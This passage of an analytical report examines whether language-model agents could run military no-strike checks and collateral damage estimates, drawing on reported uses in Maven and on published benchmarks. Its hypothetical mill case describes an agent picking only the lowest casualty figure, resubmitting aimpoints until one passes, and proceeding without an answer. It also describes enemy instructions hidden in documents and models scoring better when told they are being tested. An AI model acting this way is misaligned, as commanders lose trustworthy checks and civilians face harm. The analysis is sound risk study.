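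The design covers attacks on an enemy's AI systems, including cyberattacks, so it could not replace the ordinary estimate for a bomb. Maathuis and Cools demonstrate it with a single invented case, in which an attacker plans to disable an enemy decision-support system with malware. The system shares computing infrastructure with civilian hospitals, which might lose services as a result. The model classifies the harm by its duration, spread, severity, likelihood and the kind of force that causes it.

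Under one rule, if the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and the severity is "Severe", the assessment must include a measure to reduce the harm. A reviewer can trace which values triggered the rule, which is an advantage over a label from a trained classifier. However, the rule does not apply at a probability of 0.74, and someone has to supply the probability. If an analyst has no good way to estimate how likely a hospital is to lose its data, the rule works the same way on a guess as on a measurement. Maathuis and Cools have not tested the model against the results of real attacks.

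### Lookup, geometry, calculation and judgement

The work in the two checks falls into four kinds, and software had taken over very different shares of each.

| Kind of work | What software did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Searched for function codes; found listed sites near a target | Reported missing sites, corrected records, chose the datasets |
| Geometry | Drew the hazard area and measured distances | Set the aimpoint, outlined the target, found unlisted buildings |
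| Calculation | Applied weapon data and added up expected harm | Chose the weapon, building types and population figures |
| Judgement | Suggested possible signs of civilians or protected status | Identified the target, settled doubts about its use, weighed the harm and approved the attack |

JADOCS, FAST-CD and the Toolbox handled tasks in the first three rows and left the fourth to people. The Palantir and Athena AI tools did some of the work in the fourth row by interpreting images or reports, but their developers assigned the decision to a human. No tool described here decides whether expected harm would be excessive.

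In the other three rows, people also have to make judgements before the software has any input. For instance, an analyst outlining a compound has to decide whether a building in the corner belongs to the base.

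## What could a language-model agent do in these checks?

Older software could search a database and draw a hazard area, but it could do little with an aid worker's letter or a remark typed into a target file. A language model can read both, so an agent could do some of the reading and cross-checking that analysts still do for the two checks. US forces already use language models in their targeting software, and the Pentagon has announced plans for agents. However, no public account describes an agent running a no-strike list check or a collateral damage estimate for a real strike.

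### Language models already in use

Language models entered American targeting mainly through the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, and Palantir became its main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018. According to CSIS, a user can now select a target on Maven's map, compare the aircraft that could attack it and order the strike.

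The language models run in a layer of Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Company documents that CSIS reviewed describe three tools. Maven Threads works on documents that a user uploads, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. A unit could probably use the last two to build an assistant that searches the no-strike list, but CSIS does not report that any unit has done so.

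On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. That status gives a program its own line in the defence budget and makes it about as permanent as a Pentagon program can be. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who said forces might then start to carry out targeting on the platform, which until now had produced targets for humans to review. The official called this possibility "a big deal".

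Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced language model in Maven, under a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Washington Post reporting that US forces also used Maven and Claude to suggest coordinates in Iran.

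The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 when the company refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither restriction would obviously have covered an agent that checks targets for a human to approve.

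Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was also already in Maven. In a court statement in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, disclosed that US forces had used Grok to help fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that he said Grok supported targeting and other missions in Maven, but he did not explain what it did for any target. The government filed his statement to help end a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to stress the model's importance. It is unclear how Claude and Grok divided the work in Iran, or whether either had any part in a no-strike list check.

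Changing the model can also change how a checking tool behaves. Drinkall (2025) argues in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that choosing a model for military use means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A unit that had tested an assistant running on Claude would therefore have to test it again if it switched to Grok.

Official figures on speed do not show how long the checks took. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two reductions presumably apply to different parts of the work.

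The documented use closest to these checks comes from an Army exercise. The Pentagon reported to Congress that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. This reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, point out that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time does not by itself make the results more accurate. To judge the tool, a commander would need to know how many homes and schools it missed compared with staff working by hand. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025, which leaves few people to find out.

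Some agents already answer legal questions. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and that they could give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". He presented them as a replacement for printed manuals and did not say that any of them review targets.

### What officials and companies have proposed

The Pentagon's plans for agents are broad enough to include these checks but do not mention them. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) set up Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Stanley said that Indo-Pacific Command co-leads the project, and that his office was developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative with European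 Command. In 2025 the Pentagon also awarded xAI and other AI companies contracts for "agentic AI workflows"; xAI's contract was worth up to $200 million.

One tool under development is meant to offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). Such a tool would add to the targets waiting for a check. If each check still took an hour, staff would have a strong reason to automate the checks too.

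Palantir has shown agents doing related work. In a 2023 demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received several possible courses of action and advanced parts of the plan from the same screen. In an example from March 2026, an agent received drone detections and recommended next steps. Maven also has a tool that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. The tool includes a policy library that runs on a language model. It applies written rules to documents, so a similar design could help a lawyer find the rules for a restricted target. CSIS does not mention a version for target checks.

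Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the UK, told the defence publication Janes that the software could adapt to "the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within the law. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet and passed it on. In another example from Palantir, the platform sent the target directly to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. With so few steps after approval, the checks before approval would have to catch nearly every mistake.

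In *Beyond Targeting*, Georgetown University researchers Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) make the more modest proposal of moving air planning from spreadsheets and slides into one shared system. Staff at different headquarters now often edit separate copies of the target and no-strike lists, partly because of classification rules and poor communications. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, another may keep planning an attack from the old copy. A shared database would largely solve this problem without an agent. The researchers expect AI to help by gathering information for planners, but think it is unlikely to choose weapons and plan missions reliably.

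Outsiders may find it harder to follow these plans. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that President Trump ordered a new name for Stanley's office, now the SIO, and that experts have urged it to publish as much as it did before.

### One hypothetical target, step by step

Suppose an intelligence report describes rockets in an old flour mill on the edge of a town, and an agent has to complete both checks on the target file before a commander sees it. The example is invented, and nobody has described such an agent in use. A useful comparison is a fixed script, a program that follows the same prewritten steps for every target.

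The agent starts with the lists. A script would search them for the mill's identification number and for any protected site within a set distance. The agent could also try other spellings of the mill's name and read the remarks in nearby records. It might find a clinic that a script measuring only distance would miss, because the clinic's coordinates put it in the town centre, 600 metres away, but its address is "behind the flour mill".

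An agent that writes a new query for each target can get one wrong. If it misspells a field name or lacks access to part of the database, the search may return nothing and the agent may report "no conflict". A badly written script can fail in the same way, but a programmer who finds the fault can correct it for every later target, whereas the agent may handle 50 targets correctly and make the mistake on the next.

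For the damage estimate, the agent would send the mill's outline, the weapon and the population figures to an accredited program such as DCiDE, which would do the geometry and arithmetic. A script could do the same if all the inputs were in the file, but the agent could also look for missing ones, for instance by reading a survey to learn what the nearby flats are made of. It could then repeat the estimate for a smaller bomb or a different time of day.

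If the agent can't find an input, it may guess a plausible value. Suppose the outer half of the weapon's radius covers 12,000 square feet of flats, with four people per 1,000 square feet at night. The standard worksheet gives 12 × 4 × 0.25 = 12 casualties. If the agent assumes that half the residents have fled, the answer is 6. The accredited program calculates both correctly, but its output doesn't show that the second figure depends on a guess.

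Repeated estimates create another risk. Suppose three defensible sets of assumptions give 6, 9 and 14 casualties for the same attack. An agent told to find an acceptable option may report only the 6. Picking the lowest result makes the estimate too low when only the assumptions have changed. But running the program again with a smaller bomb is good practice, because analysts are supposed to look for a less harmful way to attack.

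The agent next reads the aid agencies' reports, where it has its biggest advantage. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that staff can hardly use such material by hand, because there is too much of it and targeting moves too fast. In this example, a three-week-old report in the local language mentions 40 displaced people sleeping in "the stores behind the mill". A script that searches for function codes would miss them, but an agent could connect the phrase to a building on the map.

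The agent could also mistranslate the report or attach it to a different mill. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an AI-assisted strike, an analyst who can't read the local dialect has to trust a machine translation because the duty translator is unavailable. The words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency procedure, which leaves the analyst three minutes to review the evidence against a man. A translation error could affect later steps in this way, but a fictional account is not evidence of how often that happens.

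Outside documents also give an enemy a way to influence the check. Fighters could post false reports of families at the mill to protect their rockets. They could also hide an instruction in a document, telling the agent to disregard other sources. Unlike a script that looks up codes, a language model may follow the hidden instruction, because its own instructions and the documents it reads both reach it as text.

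The file now contains conflicting records. The database lists the site as industrial, an intercepted message mentions rockets, and the aid agency reports families. A script might accept the newest record. An agent could work out that all three may be true, with the rockets in the mill and the families in the building behind it, and look for a recent image that shows the two buildings separately.

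A language-model agent could write a convincing explanation for a contradiction that nobody has resolved. Five reports that repeat one informant may look like five separate sources. The law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, so the agent must be able to return "unresolved", and the gate must treat that answer as a reason to stop.

The agent then reduces perhaps 60 pages to one. Unlike a script, which could only fill in a template, it can explain why the clinic's address matters. But its wording can mislead, because a phrase such as "no civilians observed" does not show whether anyone looked, and a short summary can easily omit assumptions and uncertainties the commander needs to know. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* questions whether people have meaningful control if they approve a system's final output without examining the data and steps behind it.

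At the end of the checks, the agent passes the target on or stops it. A script would stop the target if it found a listed site within range. The agent could ask for a new image of the stores, tell an analyst what to look for and hold the target until someone answers. If no one answers, it might act as if asking were enough and carry on with the old image. It could also stop so many targets without good reason that staff begin to override it.

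Small error rates add up over a sequence like this. If each of the six steps had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, and the errors were independent, about 11 per cent of targets would have at least one (1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114). In practice the errors would not be independent, because a wrong location in the first step would spoil both the estimate and the search for reports. A careful reading of the reports might, however, reveal the mistake.

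### A fixed gate or an agent-run gate

A fixed program could run the check, with the agent unable to skip it or change its result. Alternatively, the same agent could run the check itself and decide when it is complete.

| | Fixed gate | Agent-run gate |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Staff choose them in advance | The agent chooses them for each target |
| Search radius | A rule sets it from the weapon | The agent chooses it |
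| Wording of the result | Standard text, with the settings shown | The agent writes it |
| End of the check | Every required search has run | The agent judges that it has searched enough |
| Missing data | The target stops | The agent decides whether to go on |

The best argument for the agent-run gate is that an agent can adapt its checks to each target. If the rockets in the mill explode, they could kill people well beyond the bomb's radius, and the standard method leaves out secondary explosions. An agent could widen the search for this target and look for a list of clinics in the local language. A fixed program would use the same radius for the rocket store as for an empty shed, unless someone had written a rule for explosives.

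The agent might search 500 metres around one rocket store and 100 metres around the next, and report both as "clear". A commander could not compare the two results without reading the search history. The agent is also harder to test, because even if it did well on last month's targets, it may choose different sources for the next one. With a fixed gate, testers can place a known school near a target and confirm that the program finds it every time.

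A fixed gate can still fail if the agent supplies its inputs. If the agent enters the coordinates of a guardhouse 200 metres from the mill, the program will check the wrong place. The gate should therefore take the aimpoint from the order that will go to the weapon.

The agent could also submit the target repeatedly with slightly different aimpoints until one passes. This may spare the clinic, or it may exploit an error of a few metres in the clinic's recorded position. A log of every attempt would help a reviewer tell which it was.

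Whether a gate is fixed or agent-run depends on the agent's permissions. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), the artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha recommends that units specify who must approve changes to the estimation settings and no-strike lists in their software. If an agent has permission to make those changes, the gate is not actually fixed. Palantir's existing list check lets the user choose the radius and most of the datasets, so a customer who gave an agent the user's account would make it an agent-run gate without changing any code.

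A unit could also use the agent alongside the fixed program, letting it add reasons to stop but not remove a conflict the program has found. Staff would lose time checking if the agent wrongly reported families behind the mill, but if it missed families who were there, the fixed program's result would still stand. The remaining danger is that staff trust a clear result more because an agent has also searched, even if it searched poorly.

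### Why a system cannot independently check its own targets

A second check is most useful when it does not repeat the mistakes of the first. Suppose a system wrongly proposes 40 civilian buildings as targets, and a checker misses one in ten of such errors. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, four buildings get through. But if 30 of the 40 errors came from outdated database labels that the checker also relies on, it passes all 30 and still misses one in ten of the others, so 31 get through.

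An agent that checks a target it proposed may miss its own mistakes, because it uses the same data and has the same weaknesses in reading images or translating. Its earlier reasoning may also still be in the text it is working from. If it has already concluded that a site holds rockets, it may treat a report of people carrying boxes as further evidence. It may also be instructed to produce a certain number of targets, which a strict check would make harder. People have similar problems, as the Kabul car strike showed.

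A second copy of the model, working without the first copy's notes, would not see the earlier reasoning but would have the same weaknesses. A model from another company would probably make some different mistakes. The Pentagon may soon be able to arrange this, since Under Secretary Emil Michael said that it would never again depend on a single model, although he was talking about the risk of losing a supplier. Even two different models can both accept a false label if they both read it.

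A check's independence therefore depends mostly on the evidence it uses. At Minab, a second program reading the same target database would have repeated the database's error. A human reviewer needs separate evidence too. An officer who reads only the agent's summary sees the facts the agent selected and may have no way of knowing about an aid report it left out.

Moving to a single platform makes this separation harder to keep. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Using fewer systems reduces the number of outdated copies of a no-strike list, but the proposal, the check and the summary for the commander may then all come from the same record.

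## How reliable are language models at the judgements involved?

No public test has measured how often a language model wrongly clears a protected site or gets a collateral damage estimate wrong. The closest evidence comes from simulated wars, questions about military law, and civilian work such as matching names on sanctions lists. It suggests that the best recent models answer questions about the rules of targeting accurately and match most records correctly, but often fail to detect that one of their sources is wrong.

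### Drinkall's simulated air war

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (October 2025) examines which targets language models choose in 90 simulations of an air conflict between six invented countries. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The other actions ranged from diplomatic messages to cyber operations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and set the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

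The civilian and dual-use target rates are the average number of strikes per simulation on each type of target. To measure harm, Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian strike a fixed casualty value, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, by averaging the tolls of three real attacks from the past decade. One harm measure is the mean casualty value of the strikes a model chose, and the other is the mean value of the most harmful strike in each simulation.

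| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

If every country used all its actions, a simulation contained 252 actions, and even Llama 3.1 aimed only about 1.4 per cent of them at civilian targets. That is still a bad result, because the menu labelled the targets plainly and nothing forced a model to pick a hospital. The dual-use figures are harder to interpret, because dual-use targets can be lawful.

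Some of the differences between the models' averages may be due to chance. Llama 3.1's civilian target rate was significantly higher than Gemini 2.5's, but GPT-4o's was not statistically distinguishable from either. Llama 3.1 also scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on both harm measures. The region made little difference. The mean casualty value rose during the war for all three models, which is a reason to test an agent over a long sequence of steps as well as on single questions.

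Drinkall warns that the models may have been encouraged towards aggression because half the options they were given were strikes. No human players took part, so we don't know whether officers given the same options would have done better. Newer models have also replaced all three of those tested.

The simulation measured which targets models would attack. It did not test the skills needed for collateral damage estimates or no-strike list checks. The casualty values were supplied with the targets, so no model had to estimate how many people were in a building. The models also did not have to work out that a "barracks" was really a school.

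### Newer models and the law of targeting

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with details such as country names removed. The scenarios included human shields, dual-use infrastructure and military targets next to protected sites, and the models had to write a plan of action for each. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at 31 to 38.5 per cent.

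Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several competing aims. Models that named more of the relevant legal limits broke fewer of them, so Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from overlooking a limit. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average.

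These scores depend partly on the graders, a panel of three language models that were also among the nine under test. The panel graded the plans using checklists written by experts in military law. In a side experiment, five models judged 27 sample cases, first with a checklist and then without one. They agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the checklist and 71.1 per cent without it. With the checklist, they wrongly judged 6.2 per cent of lawful decisions to be unlawful, compared with 20.0 per cent without it. The sample is small, but it is the nearest evidence on whether a model can apply a long set of written rules like the no-strike instruction. It suggests that giving the model specific questions works better than asking whether a strike seems lawful.

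Language models are better at answering questions about rules than at applying them. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them older or small, on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. GPT-4o shared the top score, but it chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. In the related field of human rights, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used realistic scenarios instead of questions about rules, and the models' overall scores were only 0.34 to 0.58 out of 1.

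Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that said they were "tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Civilian victims were the most influential factor for three models without the sentence and for 12 with it. A military that tests a checking agent with questions that are obviously part of a test may therefore get a better result than it will see in use, although starting a war is a different decision from clearing a target, and real tests are seldom so explicit.

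### Matching names and places

A no-strike check often involves deciding whether two differing records describe the same place. Banks face a similar problem when they screen customers against sanctions lists, where a missed match can bring a very large fine. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a rule-based program already used for this work, using 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources. The table converts some of the results into errors per thousand.

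| | Real matches missed, per 1,000 | Wrong matches, per 1,000 reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 6 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 9 |

Both language models beat the old rule-based program on the usual combined score. The ranking could be different for a no-strike check, because a missed match is much worse than a false alarm. By that standard the old program is the safest of the three, although GPT-5.2 Pro judged only 800 pairs and its small disadvantage may be due to chance. A unit that used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out the program's false alarms could also discard about 80 of every 1,000 real matches.

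The rules and the language models fail in different ways. The rules gave a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, to two men in Pakistan with the same name, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differed. The language models handled such conflicts better. Their errors came mostly from names written in different scripts, such as Latin and Arabic, and from treating small typing errors as proof that two records were unrelated. Both problems are likely in a list of clinics that combines American records with local ones.

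It can be hard to tell whether two database records refer to the same place. *Omni Geometry Representation Learning vs Large Language Models for Geospatial Entity Resolution* (Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, 2025) gives examples from New Zealand. Two databases draw almost identical boundaries for Aoraki/Mount Cook National Park but put its central point more than 7 kilometres apart. Makara Cemetery and Makara Cemetery Road have similar names and overlap on the map, but only one is a cemetery. Language models were competitive with specialised software at matching such records.

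These tests mostly involve deciding whether two given records match. In a no-strike check, most proposed targets should match nothing on the list, so a program that always looks for the closest record can produce false matches. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a matching method based on language models that, with a fixed cutoff, beat two established programs on every test except one. In that test, the researcher had removed the true match for one in five searches from a list of voters.

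### Noticing bad data and admitting uncertainty

An agent that checks a target also has to recognise when its evidence is too old, too limited or contradictory. The most relevant recent test is about land use. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents four decades of raw satellite data for 56 sites and asked what had changed on the ground. The sites were mostly areas 10 to 30 kilometres across, so the test shows little about whether agents can spot a change as small as a new gate in a school wall.

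The right answer to 12 of the questions was that the evidence was insufficient, and each agent tried each question three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer in all 36 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but Gemini 3 Flash in only five. A unit that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of this caution without any visible change in how the tool works.

Some agents were too cautious. When asked to identify something from images, such as forest loss or new buildings, GPT-6 Astra and two related models declined to answer in 46 to 67 per cent of attempts, mostly without looking at an image. The answers they did give were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time. At a gate, each needless abstention would count as a false alarm.

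Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents would notice a faulty source. They altered the data from one satellite, although nothing had changed on the ground, and left intact the data from another satellite that would have exposed the fault. The agents then gave wrong answers to 53.5 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. They blamed the instrument in only 3.5 per cent of the failed attempts. One agent noted that a second satellite showed no significant decline in vegetation, but still reported a decline. The failure at Minab was similar, in that other sources contradicted the database label. The test is the strongest evidence against assuming that an agent will catch an outdated record just because the correct information is available.

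Language models also make worse decisions when reports contradict each other. In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its tactical decisions. Its score fell to 0.74 when Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with conflicting reports. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the other.

Letting a model say "I don't know" helps some models far more than others. On *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of where models' financial knowledge runs out, GPT-6 Astra answered 53.8 per cent of questions correctly when it had to choose an option. When it could abstain, it did so on 96.4 per cent of questions and got 98.4 per cent of the rest right. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on 63.7 per cent and got only 52.2 per cent of the rest right, so the fact that it gave an answer was poor evidence that the answer was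 correct.

Missing information is especially hard to notice when the remaining documents form a coherent story. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 business tasks in which the agent often lacked permission to read an important document. In one, the visible papers supported a company purchase, while a restricted annex revealed an uninsured liability. In early trials on tasks of this kind, a Claude Opus model never presented an incomplete answer as complete, and GPT-4o did so in about 5 per cent of the incomplete cases. However, in the company purchase task, a visible document stated that restricted material existed. When an analyst's note is in an unconnected database, like the note about the Minab school, there may be no such clue.

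### Has testing kept up with use?

Shoker and Dorsey argue on the law blog Opinio Juris that militaries have adopted language models much faster than anyone has learned to test them for this work. AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and Shoker and Dorsey say the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover the law of war or military decision support. New laws on "catastrophic risks" tend to copy the companies' priorities, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave out targeting software.

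Shoker and Dorsey's second complaint is that most existing tests put fixed questions to a model in calm conditions. They want tests of the whole system, including the data, the screens, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work, because a model that does well by itself may do badly when people have seconds to review each of thousands of results. They think states should have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law.

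The published tests support much of this argument. *WARBENCH* and *ARMOR 2025* appeared more than a year after Claude entered Maven, and neither includes a human operator or a target database. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* adds that the Pentagon has no specific requirement to ensure that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. The Pentagon may have run classified tests, so testing may be less neglected than it looks, but outsiders still have no error rates to examine. Simple tests are still useful for ruling models out, since a model that approves strikes on hospitals in a simple test is unlikely to do better under pressure.

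### What an error rate means for 10,000 targets

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when the number of targets is large. Suppose, using invented figures, that commanders propose 10,000 targets and that 2 per cent of them, or 200, have a real conflict with a protected site. An automated check that misses 5 per cent of those conflicts would miss 10.

real conflicts = 10,000 × 0.02 = 200

false clearances = 200 × 0.05 = 10

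The check finds the other 190 conflicts. Only 10 of the more than 9,000 targets it clears are protected sites, so a report that it "cleared targets with 99.9 per cent accuracy" would be true. But the report would not show that forces may now attack those 10 sites.

The check will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 targets that have no conflict, that adds 490 false alarms to the 190 real ones, so only 28 per cent of the 680 alarms are real. Reviewing all 680 at half an hour each takes 340 hours, or almost three days for ten analysts on 12-hour shifts.

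Staff could make the check more sensitive. The second row of this table shows a hypothetical case in which this cuts missed conflicts to 1 per cent but raises false alarms to 20 per cent.

| Setting | False clearances | Real alarms | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 190 | 490 | 340 |
| Sensitive | 2 | 198 | 1,960 | 1,079 |

The sensitive setting prevents eight false clearances but adds 739 hours of work, or about 92 hours for each one prevented. That is little work to protect a school or a hospital, but on the first day of a war there may be nobody free to do it. If tired analysts hurried the reviews and wrongly dismissed 10 per cent of the 190 real alarms under the normal setting, they would clear another 19 protected sites, almost twice as many as the software missed.

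### Why a second check may find little

Like an agent that checks its own proposals, a second check adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the first. If it also missed 5 per cent of conflicts, but independently of the first check, it would leave very few of the 10 false clearances:

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

But if eight of the 10 sites are missing from the database or have the wrong function code, a second check that reads the same database can't find them. It would miss 5 per cent of the other two as well, which leaves:

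8 + (2 × 0.05) = 8.1

About eight false clearances remain, 16 times as many as the simple calculation predicts. Searching recent images would help more, even if it revealed only half of the eight sites.

Different language models can also share errors that don't come from the database. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to share more errors. None of these studies tested target checks, where models might share more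 or fewer errors.

Reliability also depends on how a unit combines the answers. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 per cent), yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A no-strike gate can instead stop a target whenever any checker objects. This rule would act on a correct objection from a single checker, but also on every false alarm. If two checkers each wrongly and independently flagged 5 per cent of harmless targets, the 490 false alarms in the example would grow to about 956.

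## Does automation turn the checks into a formality or improve them?

Critics of automated targeting fear that officers will approve whatever a program has cleared, which would make the checks a formality. Supporters expect fewer mistakes because software can compare every target with every list. Both could be right about the same system, since a program that never skips a comparison may also make its users less likely to question the result.

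The critics' argument has four steps:

1. A numeric result invites commanders to set a threshold and simply compare the two numbers.
2. People defer to a result that looks complete.
3. Faster targeting leaves them no time for doubt.
4. Approval therefore no longer involves judgement.

### Numbers and thresholds

The legal scholar Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI tools may reduce the proportionality assessment to a calculation. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires context, ethical deliberation and reasoning in words, whereas the tools supply counts and probabilities. A commander who relies on the tools may make a decision that their output seems to justify but the law doesn't allow.

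Dorsey thinks this trend predates AI. Militaries were already using casualty models, blast radius calculations and casualty cutoff values, and she sees AI as the next step because it adds speed and scale. She also accepts that such tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

The screen could show the same collateral damage estimate, "4, below the limit", for a working headquarters and a nearly abandoned checkpoint, although only the attack on the headquarters may be lawful.

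Defenders of thresholds can reply that commanders have to accept some level of harm whether or not anyone writes it down. When the Pentagon dropped its cutoff value, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that a number had at least forced people to discuss the question. A written limit also lets outsiders see what commanders were willing to accept. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, an essay otherwise very critical of military AI, points out that the same legal principles apply whatever the technology and that people can reassess the numbers.

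The effect of automation depends largely on how the system handles estimates below the cutoff. The American cutoff sent high estimates to a more senior officer, but a commander still had to approve attacks with lower ones. A program that released every target below the cutoff would remove that decision from most attacks, because most estimates are presumably low.

The objection applies less to the no-strike list check, which produces either a match or no match. But an officer could mistake "no match" for "no civilians".

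### Deference to a finished result

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who approves an attack after a false clearance makes an error of omission.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found strong deference to AI advice in a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian from memory. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants, who didn't know the advice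 was random, could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Those who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, participants took the decisions seriously, and the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

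When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answer in 98.8 per cent of cases and became more confident in it, even though the robot's agreement was no more informative than a coin toss. This is the result closest to a false clearance, in which an officer who already believes that a building is military receives a reassuring "no conflict".

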